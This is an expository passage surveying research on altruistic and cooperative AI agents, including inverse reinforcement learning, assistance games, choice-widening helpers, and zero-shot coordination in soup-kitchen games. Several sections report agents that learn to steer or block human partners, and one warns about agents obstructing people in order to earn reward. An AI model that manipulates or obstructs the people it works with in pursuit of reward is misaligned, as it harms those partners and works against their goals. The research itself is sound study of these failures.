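The most direct approach, used by Oliveira and colleagues, is to train the agent on the inferred reward as if it were the agent's own. This requires recordings of people in the agent's position and a copy of the game for training. The agent should then give up about as much for its partner as those people did.

In practice the agent may give up less. If the players passed an onion 16% of the time, the fitted altruism weight is λ = 0.17 at a precision of κ = 1. Passing changes the agent's reward by −2.5 + 5 × 0.17 = −1.65, so an agent that always takes the better action never passes an onion. In the model, the players' gifts are occasional departures from their best action, which a well-trained agent doesn't make. The designer could make the agent choose as noisily as the players did, but it would then also copy their mistakes at the stove.

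*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raises another objection. Someone's behaviour in the morning may show that they want coffee, but a robot that adopted their reward would try to get coffee for itself. Similarly, an agent with a chef's reward is rewarded for making its own soup, which takes time it could spend helping its partner. The designer can raise λ by hand after inference, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did, but the agent still serves the goals of the people in the recordings. If they all made onion soup, for example, the agent will bring onions to a partner who is making tomato soup.

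### Pursuing the partner's goal

The remedy in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is to make the partner's reward the robot's only objective and leave the robot uncertain what that reward is. The result is a Markov game between a human and a robot, with three special parts:

- a set of possible reward parameters θ, which describe what the human might want;
- one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same;
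- the probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know.

At the start, chance draws θ and only the human sees it. The two then act at the same time, and each sees what the other did. The robot's policy can use past states and actions but not past rewards, so it has to infer θ from the human's behaviour, as in Bayesian IRL:

P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Recordings of earlier players can supply both factors, namely how common each goal is and how people with that goal act.

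In the kitchen, let θ be either "onion soup" or "tomato soup", with even odds. Passing an onion gains the partner 5 points if they want it and loses them 8 if they don't, because an unwanted onion blocks the bridge. Passing one straight away is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5 points on average, so the robot waits. The partner then steps towards the onion store, which an onion cook does 80% of the time and a tomato cook 30%. This raises the probability of onion soup to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30) = 73%. Passing the onion is now worth about 1.5 points, so the robot passes it.

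This calculation leaves out the 2.5 points that the onion was worth in the robot's own soup. Unless the partner cares about the robot's soup, the robot will spend the whole round serving the partner.

The robot's belief about θ contains all the useful information from the history of play. Finding the best pair of policies is therefore a planning problem for one decision-maker who can't see part of the state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step, however, the planner has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ. With six actions and ten possible rewards, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to reduce the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already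 knows θ. The method also drops the assumption that the human acts perfectly.

### Why people may teach

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them has a reason to play differently. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. An expert working alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers that the human prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

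In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned better policies from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. The expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the other good places.

The instructions given to players in recorded games therefore matter. People who know that an agent will learn from them may make moves intended to inform it, and an ordinary IRL method will treat those moves as evidence of their preferences. A robot built to expect teaching may read too much into the moves of a partner who just happened to move towards the tomatoes. The best pair of policies also depends on the two players having agreed on their roles beforehand, but a designer can program only one of the players.

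### Helping to build a house nobody has described

Earlier research had solved such games, also called *assistance games*, only with small numbers of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person can see a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. Either can place or break blocks. Each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns both players 1 point, and each action that takes it further away loses them 1 point.

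PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. A few changes to training, such as rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding it this way could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. An agent that earns points for every onion it delivers would likewise have a reason to block its partner's way to the onion store.

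Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. It works as follows:

1. The network reads the history of play. It predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.
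2. The search tries out sequences of actions in simulation, drawing the person's replies from the predictions and averaging the reward over the possible houses.
3. The assistant favours the actions that the search explored most.
4. After a batch of play with simulated people, training compares the predictions with the actual houses and actions, and adjusts the network.

For example, if the network predicts a 70% chance that a wall block belongs at some location, placing it has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so it is usually better to wait until the person has built more.

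Training requires thousands of episodes, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated people. They recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses, with an experienced player assisting in half of the episodes, and compared several ways of modelling the builders. The table shows three of these, and a lower prediction error is better.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
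|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behavioural clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Actual people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward maximiser builds far too fast, and the clone builds too slowly because its small errors add up. A combination of the two comes closest to people overall, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant. With this simulated partner, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player built about 3% and saved the partner only four actions.

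Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in varied order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human who couldn't see the blueprint either. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitator's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

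The study is small. The imitator's poor rating may also partly reflect a lack of data, since it had only nine recordings of expert help to learn from. Participants particularly liked how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The assistant can therefore work towards the wrong goal for a while, but the person can redirect it without explaining anything.

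To achieve this, the designers had to supply a fast copy of the game, a collection of realistic houses and the rule that correct blocks earn points. They used the recordings to model how people act when their goal is known, not to infer what people value. In a kitchen, the designer would have to supply a similar range of things that partners might want.

### Learning by changing the help

A helper's behaviour can hide what its partner wants. Suppose the partner prefers tomato soup, but the tomatoes are even further away than the onions. If the agent leaves onions on the bridge every round, the partner will make onion soup and the agent will see no sign of this preference. If the agent leaves an onion and a tomato, the partner's choice will reveal it.

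*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* studies how a helper can learn a reward that both players share but only the partner knows. At the start of each episode, the helper commits to a policy. The partner sees the policy and responds, and the helper learns from the response. Each policy changes the effects of the partner's actions, as a different set of rules for the same game would.

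If the partner always responds optimally, the helper can start each episode by picking at random a reward function under which all the partner's past responses were optimal, then committing to the best policy for it. The partner's new response rules out more reward functions. The helper's average loss per episode approaches zero, provided that any reward function that would lead it to play badly also predicts a response the partner might not give. A helper with full control of the rules could do even better, because there is always some policy whose optimal response reveals the reward up to its scale and a constant.

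The main test was a simulated maze on a seven-by-seven grid. The partner steered a cart towards three hidden rewards, and at each step the helper could unlock two of the four doors around the cart. The helper learned to cooperate better by changing which doors it opened than an agent that saw only how the partner responded to its initial policy. This was also true when the partner chose noisily, even though the comparison agent then received more and more recordings of the partner's responses to that policy.

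The drawback is that some episodes are partly experiments. A cook who needs tomatoes may get a round of useless onions, or a partner may go without help while the agent watches what they do. The method also assumes that the partner knows the agent's policy in advance. A person who has to work it out during play may respond to what the agent did last round, and the agent would then misread the response.

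### Widening the partner's choices

A helper can also do without an estimate of the partner's goal and try to give the partner more options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, justify this with earlier theoretical work, which found that having more reachable states is useful for most goals. They propose three measures of a partner's choice:

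- *discrete choice*, the number of states the partner can reach within n steps;
- *entropic choice*, the entropy of the partner's state n steps ahead, given the helper's actions, which also takes into account how likely each state is;
- *immediate choice*, the entropy of the partner's next action.

An onion on the bridge increases discrete choice for both kinds of cook, because either can now pick it up. So the agent would offer onions to a tomato cook too, which is harmless unless the onion gets in the way.

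Immediate choice, measured as the entropy of a partner's next action, can be misleading when the partner knows what they want. Suppose a partner is equally likely to wait or walk to the store when the bridge is empty, so the entropy is 1 bit. When there is an onion on the bridge, they take it 95% of the time, and the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. A helper that maximised immediate choice at that step would keep the onion, even though the partner wants it.

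In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulated tests, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for its partner, and it learned to do so when it looked far enough ahead. In another, the partner's goal lay at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance because the corridor offered the partner few choices.

The method also worked in a foraging game where two agents must stand beside an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the partner's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected their partner better than helpers trained on the partner's reward, perhaps because the partner's choices change at every step while captures are rare. In both games, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed choice directly from the partner's policy. With a human partner, the agent would first have to estimate that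 policy from observations.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a related measure, the information that a person's current action gives about their future state:

I(a_H; s⁺ | s) = average of log [P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s)]

Here s⁺ is a state some way into the future. Suppose the partner is equally likely to go to the bridge or stay put, and we look only at whether they have an onion afterwards. If the bridge is empty, they have none either way, so the information is zero. If it holds an onion, their choice determines whether they have one, so the information is 1 bit. The agent learns to estimate this quantity from play with the partner, then uses the estimate as a reward. It has to observe the partner's actions but doesn't need a list of their possible goals.

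The paper proves that, for a long enough planning horizon, this measure sets a lower bound on the reward that a noisily rational person earns on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The result therefore supports widening choice when the helper knows nothing about the goal, but it gives no guarantee for a chef who wants one particular soup.

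In three soup kitchens with a shared score, the helper worked with a behavioural clone of human players. The table shows average rewards.

| Kitchen | Widening influence | Inferring a reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal halves | 72 | 60 | 59 |
| Ring | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Cramped room | 91 | 39 | 69 |

The reward-inferring agent beat random play only in the kitchen with unequal halves, and only marginally, so beating this agent is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general. In the ring kitchen, the choice-widening agent followed its partner's lead and added an onion to an empty pot, although another pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the partner's actions but was not the quickest way to make soup.

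People don't always want more options. The paper gives the example of a family who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A helper that maximised their options would work against their decision. When several people share a kitchen, the designer also has to decide whose options count. This kind of helper also has no goal of its own to weigh against its partner's options, so nothing in its reward limits how much of its own soup it gives up.

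### Judging a partner's situation by one's own reward

An agent that already knows what is good for itself can use this to estimate what is good for others. In Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent learns a model f of its own reward from its own experience. It then applies the model to what it sees another agent j do:

estimated reward of j = f(what j observed, j's action, what j observed next)

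A chef agent that has earned 10 points for serving a soup will estimate that its partner also gets 10 points for serving one. In some versions, the agent also uses its own estimate of future reward to judge the partner's position, so it rates a partner holding an onion as better off than one far from the onions. A designer could replace f with a reward inferred from recordings of people, which would connect this method to IRL.

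The agent then uses the estimates to compute a social preference, such as concern for the others' average reward or inequity aversion. The designer sets the weights, which determine how much of its own reward the agent gives up. With simple concern for a single partner, the agent passes an onion if the weight is above 0.5, as with λ. Mohamed and colleagues compared two ways of using the estimates, adding them to the agent's reward or using them only to weight its learning updates. Inequity aversion worked better when added to the reward, while simple concern generally worked better when used to weight the updates.

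The method was tested on simulated agents in three games. In Escape Room with five agents, three must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish learners never pulled it and earned nothing. The best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that could see the others' true rewards.

In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game that McKee and colleagues also used, the agents that collected the most apples in total had access to the others' rewards and aimed to raise their average. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest got none. Inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards collected about 12% less in total but split both the cleaning and the apples about equally.

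The method did worse in Commons Harvest, a game about overpicking, like Hughes and colleagues' Harvest. Agents that cared about the others' average reward, which they estimated themselves, collected twice as many apples as selfish learners. Those given the true rewards instead collected even more. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor estimates. The reward model relied on image features that the policy had learned for another purpose, and a penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated the reward model's training. But most of the group gained little from the true rewards, since nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

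In Escape Room, every group that learned to escape also divided the work unfairly. The same agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost a point each time, although taking turns would have earned everyone 3.4 points on average. Mohamed and colleagues tried to correct this by keeping a ledger of each agent's estimated returns over past episodes and giving less weight to the gains of agents that were ahead. The agents then shared the lever-pulling, but the group earned only about a quarter of the maximum because the agents had no way to tell whose turn it was. In a kitchen with several AI helpers, the one closest to the onions could similarly end up doing all the fetching.

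When agents could see only part of the map, inequity aversion in the reward stopped producing cooperation, because they misjudged each other's prospects and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Simple concern for others in the learning updates still worked.

The tomato cook is a more basic problem, since an agent that earns points from onion soup will judge a partner with an onion to be well off. Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest. Self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents that knew the true rewards. But all five wanted apples, and the researchers acknowledge that a model of one's own reward can't handle agents who want different things. They suggest using one's own reward as a starting guess and correcting it with IRL.

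### Steering a partner

An agent can also raise its reward by changing what its partner does. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people making soup for a shared score. Twenty recordings showed ordinary play, and in five others one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to counters. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings and a known reward, with no further play. The researchers then changed the reward so that a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it.

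The trained agent learned to put a plate next to its partner, who dropped an onion and used the plate to serve the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose, but some players had put plates down on counters, and some had picked up a plate that happened to be close by. The algorithm combined these two behaviours. If having a plate nearby leads to a 40-point delivery half the time, it is worth 20 points, so the algorithm also assigns value to putting a plate there.

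A second experiment gave double points for soups made only of tomatoes. Hong and colleagues added a network that summarised the partner's recent behaviour, so the agent could respond when the partner changed strategy. The agent learned to block a partner heading for the onions, and to go back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

Ten people played with the agents in both experiments. Pairs with these agents did better at the end of a round than at the start, and scored higher than pairs with behavioural clones. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, the agents from the second experiment did no better than the alternatives, so their advantage came from changing what people did rather than from doing more of the work themselves.

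These partners shared the score, so they gained points from being steered, even though they didn't know about the new rule. If the scores were separate, a selfish agent could learn to use the same skill against its partner, such as by luring the partner away from a pot the agent wanted to use. Hong and colleagues warn that influencing people towards the wrong objective can harm them, and give the example of recommender systems that waste people's time.

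A single action may not show whether an agent is helping or steering, since both kinds of agent might put an onion within a partner's reach. The difference appears when the partner refuses the onion. An agent trying to find out what its partner wants will treat the refusal as evidence and may bring tomatoes instead. A steering agent keeps the same objective, takes the refusal only as a sign that this approach failed, and may next try blocking the way to the tomatoes. Removing examples of manipulation from the recordings would not prevent steering, because the agent with the plate had no such examples to copy.

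## Testing the agent with new partners and in new situations

An agent that helps one kind of partner well in one kitchen may not help well when the kitchen, the partner or the task changes. The table lists four separate tests.

| Test | What changes | What the designer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New layout | How actions lead from one situation to the next | The reward, with a newly trained policy |
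| New partner | The other player's policy | The reward and the policy, with no practice together |
| New layout and new partner | Both | The same policy, with no practice in the new kitchen or with the new partner |
| New task | What there is to give and to gain | The reward, once someone has decided what its features correspond to |

Oliveira and colleagues tested their agents in new layouts and on a new task, the donation game, but had no human behaviour in either to compare with the agents'. Research on new partners studies *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. This research mostly uses known rewards, so it tests the agent's policy and not the inference of a reward.

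A designer can retrain an agent for a new kitchen before anyone plays there, but can't retrain it for every stranger.

### A reward that fits one kitchen and misleads in another

Suppose two corridors lead away from the onion store. In the first kitchen, the bridge is at the end of the left corridor, and the right corridor ends at a wall. A chef values each onion that reaches the bridge at 10 points. Two reward functions explain the chef's deliveries equally well:

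| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the left corridor with an onion | 0 | 5 |
| Leaving the left corridor with the onion still in hand | 0 | −5 |
| Pressing "interact" at the end of the left corridor, onion in hand | 0 | 5 |
| An onion arriving on the bridge | 10 | 0 |

Rewards A and B both give 10 points for every delivery. Reward B is reward A with potential-based shaping, except that it gives the points for the chef's actions instead of their result.

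Now the designer moves the bridge to the end of the right corridor and trains a new agent on each reward. The agent with reward A goes right and delivers onions. The agent with reward B goes left, faces a wall and presses "interact" until the round ends. Each press earns it 5 points because it is still holding the onion.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this kind of change in a simulated maze. The agent had to go left round a wall during training and right round it in the test. With rewards that could depend on actions, the agent took its old route, which was now blocked. It reliably reached the goal only with a reward that depended on the state alone and was learned with the paper's own method.

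The paper also proves a condition under which this restriction works. A reward that depends only on the state can't include a shaping term that varies with the action, so all states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere and shaping adds only a constant. A "do nothing" action helps meet this condition because a chef can then either stay in the current state or move to the next one, which links the two.

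The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. A chef who simply likes passing onions breaks this assumption, since their reward comes from an action. Restricting the learned reward to the state can also lower performance when the environment is the same as in training. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

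A reward that transfers to a new situation may still train an agent less well than the true reward would. In another test, the researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the learned state-only reward crawled forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the undamaged robot didn't move forwards and scored −59.

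### How different the recorded kitchens must be

Recordings from two environments can remove the ambiguity without requiring the reward to depend only on the state, provided the environments meet the rank condition. But that condition assumes perfect knowledge of the players' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it can be badly misleading when a researcher has only recordings.

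Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The player earns 1 point for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the player does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. The player's choices barely matter in either environment, so the player chooses almost at random. The opposite of the true reward therefore fits those choices nearly as well as the true reward does. The two environments still meet the rank condition, however small the increase in probability is.

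In a third environment, the player can choose to stay in state 1. An agent trained on the opposite reward leaves whenever it can. Its return is about 4.8 points below the best possible, in a task where earning 1 point at every step gives a return of 10. Recordings of a chef with two partners who almost never touch the bridge would have the same weakness.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a subspace, which one can picture as a plane through the origin. Where two such planes meet at a wide angle, few changes are close to both, so recordings from the two environments narrow the reward down well. At a small angle, some large changes nearly fit both. Adding a constant to the reward always fits both, so the smallest angle between the subspaces is always zero and the useful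 one is the second smallest, θ₂. The loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here ε̂ is how far the recorded players fall short of the best play under the inferred reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the game and on how noisily the players choose. If θ₂ falls from 60° to 10°, the bound becomes about 33 times looser, so the fit must be that much better to give the same guarantee.

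A reward learned in a single kitchen can still transfer to a similar one. The bound then depends on the largest angle between the two kitchens, and part of the error remains however many recordings there are. This gives some support for reusing the reward after moving a counter by one square, but much less for reusing it after rebuilding the kitchen.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and their constants can be very large. With the usual model of noisy choices, the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the player plans. The bound is more useful for comparing possible recording sites than for certifying an agent. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's test, simulated players crossed a grid in a north or an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

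### Choosing where to record

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. After each recording, their program calculates how strongly the best policy in each available environment depends on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It then requests the next recording from the environment where this dependence is strongest.

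They tested it on random games with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 recordings of simulated experts, drawn from up to ten environments, and was then evaluated in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss in any of the new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | 2.9 | 12.6 |
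| IRL, taking the environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

IRL from a single environment did slightly worse than behavioural cloning. When the environments were evenly varied, most of the improvement came from the variety itself. Careful selection mattered more when some environments were nearly identical and others were very different.

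In a second test, the program chose which of 100 mazes to use for each recording. With 20 recordings, it did as well as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is attractive in itself. The equivalent in the soup game would be to record people in a kitchen with the bridge walled off. If they still carried onions towards it, habit or a liking for the route would partly explain their behaviour in the ordinary kitchen.

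The method assumes that the precision is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The tests involved one player at a time. With two people, the researcher would also have to choose the partners.

### Why agents trained with themselves fail with strangers

In *self-play*, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This has produced very strong players of Go and other competitive games, but in a cooperative game it encourages habits that a new partner may not share. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* gives the example of two players who meet head-on and must step aside. Two agents trained together can settle on either side and always pass each other successfully. If separately trained pairs pick each side equally often, two agents from different pairs will match half the time. In a kitchen with three independent choices like this, they will match on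 all three only one time in eight.

Researchers measure how well agents work with new partners by *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained self-play agents in several simulated kitchens where two chefs make soup and share the score. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents scored 287 with copies of themselves and 41 in cross-play. In a kitchen where the chefs must pass ingredients across a counter, they scored 200 with copies and 10 in cross-play. People are likely to be even harder partners, since they hesitate, make mistakes and change their minds.

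### Human models, varied partners and hidden preferences

As an early remedy, Carroll and colleagues trained a behavioural clone to imitate people from recordings of their play, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. Agents trained this way did better with people than self-play agents did. However, someone has to record people in each kitchen, and a clone of average play may not resemble any particular partner.

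In 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* replaced the clone with a varied pool of artificial partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained 32 self-play agents separately so that they formed different habits. They kept untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each, making 96 partners in all. A new agent then practised with all of these partners, which did not change as it learned, so it had to adapt to them.

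Practising with weaker versions of the training partners mattered most. The new agent delivered 10.6 soups per episode together with a behavioural clone of people, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

The researchers also had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each with agents trained by different methods. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play agents or with agents trained on a human model, and participants preferred it as a partner. It also split its work between two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents kept to one.

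Partners can also differ in what they like. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing technique that gives each practice partner a random extra reward during its training, to imitate human biases. For example, one partner might like putting onions on counters, and another might avoid a particular pot. The agent that practises with them can't see these extra rewards and has to cope with the behaviour they produce.

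Random preferences are a guess about what people are like. A designer could get better ones by using IRL to infer a reward for each recorded player, then train one practice partner on each reward. The pool would then include generous, selfish and easily distracted partners in realistic proportions. Errors in the inferred rewards would carry over to the partners.

A larger pool of training partners creates another problem, which Ni and colleagues illustrate with a signalling game. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D, and the other guesses the number. Each trained pair has its own code. As the number of codes grows, a single agent trained with all of the senders stops identifying which sender it faces and instead uses a strategy that works acceptably with most of them.

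To solve this, they sort the practice partners into groups and train a specialist for each group. They measure how similar two pairs are by dividing the pairs' combined score when they swap partners (cross-play) by their combined score with their own partners. If two pairs each earn 200 with their own partners and 100 after swapping, the similarity is 0.5. During a game, a network estimates what the new partner is trying to do, such as fetch an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the closest group. In the soup game, this method did better than a single agent trained with the whole pool, and its advantage grew with the size of the pool.

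### Varied kitchens

In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that training an agent in many different kitchens could partly replace training it with many different partners. They trained a single self-play agent on a stream of computer-generated layouts. A habit such as "always use the left pot" is of little use when the pots keep moving, so the agent has to learn more general ways of working.

Kang and colleagues vary how practice partners behave without changing the kitchen layout. They pick a few states and penalise a partner for coming close to them, so the partner has to find another way to make soup. For instance, if the penalised square is on the usual route to the pot, the partner goes round the other side. Penalising a state that every recipe requires, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much each penalty reduces the partner's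 score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones. The agent trains without penalties, half the time with copies of itself and half with these rerouted partners.

The table gives their cross-play scores.

| Training method | Counter circuit | Ring | Cramped room | Passing across a counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
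| Varied kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| Penalised states | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Training with varied kitchens beat training with varied partners in only one of the four layouts, despite using 100 times as many training steps. In the counter circuit, removing the rerouted partners cut the score of Kang and colleagues' method from 168 to 38. They also tested their agent with 40 people. It scored highest in all five kitchens and bumped into its partner least often per delivery, and people rated it the smoothest to work with.

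### New kitchens and new partners together

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine both kinds of variety. According to their account, Jha and colleagues had tried this without success using standard networks. Their method, published in November 2026, has two stages:

1. Train several self-play agents separately on generated kitchens, and keep early, middle and late versions of each as practice partners.
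2. Train a new agent with these partners, which no longer change, again on generated kitchens.

The new agent also learns to predict the game's next state from what it has seen so far and its own action. The next state also depends on the partner's move, so the agent must anticipate the partner to predict it well. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction task.

A simple foraging game shows the separate effects of varying partners and varying layouts during training. The game has two goals, and two agents earn a reward when both stand on the same one. All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Self-play on varied layouts handled moved goals but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the goal positions changed, it scored about half as much as the combined method.

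Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two soup kitchens, the ring or the counter circuit. After a tutorial, each person played one 200-step episode with each of six agents, in random order, and rated every agent afterwards. For each method, the program drew one of eight separately trained agents, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single lucky training run.

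The combined method earned a significantly higher average score than all five others. People also rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Four of the other methods had trained in the kitchens used for the test, while the combined method had never seen them. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can cope with a new layout and a new human partner at the same time.

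The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearest pot held one onion and another pot held two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot, where the partner would probably add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the other pot and complete the soup itself. Its internal estimate of skill loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game.

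The new kitchens had different layouts but the same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the agent can handle new tasks. One short episode per agent shows little about how people and agents adapt to each other over time. The comparison leaves out Kang and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show which of the two methods works better.

### Programs written by coding agents

*Coding agents* are large language models with tools for writing and running programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave several of them the rules of a cooperative game and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The coding agents could test their programs only with copies of themselves and had no access to the internet or the game's source code. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, from differently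 worded instructions. The finished programs ran without help from the model.

One of the games was Overcooked V2, a newer version of the soup game in which some layouts require partners to agree on a convention while playing. In two such layouts, the best of four earlier methods scored 6 and 23 in cross-play, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 and 218. The coding agents did best in all six layouts. Programs written by different models also worked well together, especially those by the most capable models.

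These models' training data may have included descriptions of the games. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and its programs still beat the four earlier methods in all of them. The coding agents also did well in two layouts the researchers designed themselves.

The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs that depended more on private habits, and the gap between self-play and cross-play widened. Designers therefore have to ask for a good partner, even when they use a capable model.

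The study included no human participants. The closest substitute came from Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, where one test partner was a bot that follows human players' conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with this bot at first and 20.3 after the model had read a description of the conventions. The bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. With other bots, trained on records of human games, Fable's programs scored 19.3, about the same as the best earlier method. A neural network trained by self-play to stay close to a program by GPT-6 Astra scored 21.8.

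This could greatly reduce the work of adapting an IRL agent to a new kitchen. A designer could give a coding agent the rules of the new kitchen and a reward inferred from people, and ask for a program that maximises that reward with unfamiliar partners. But a good program can't make up for an error in the reward. Given reward B from the two-corridor example, even a very capable coding agent would write a program that presses "interact" at a wall.

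### Why these scores don't measure altruism

Both players receive the same reward in all these games, so a selfish agent has the same best policy as an altruistic one and could get the top score in every test.

People's ratings can't show whether an agent is altruistic, because a partner who keeps out of the way and fills the right pot is pleasant to work with even if it does so only for the points. If each player had a separate score, an agent that could recognise an unskilled partner might use this to take the shared pot first.

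An agent still needs to coordinate well to help effectively. Suppose an agent scored separately from its partner leaves no onions on the bridge. It may be unwilling to give them up, or it may never have learned that this partner collects them there. Testing the agent in the same kitchen under both scoring rules would help to distinguish these explanations. If it passes onions smoothly when the score is shared but keeps them when the scores are separate, it has the skill but puts little weight on its partner's score.

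### A test of transferred altruism

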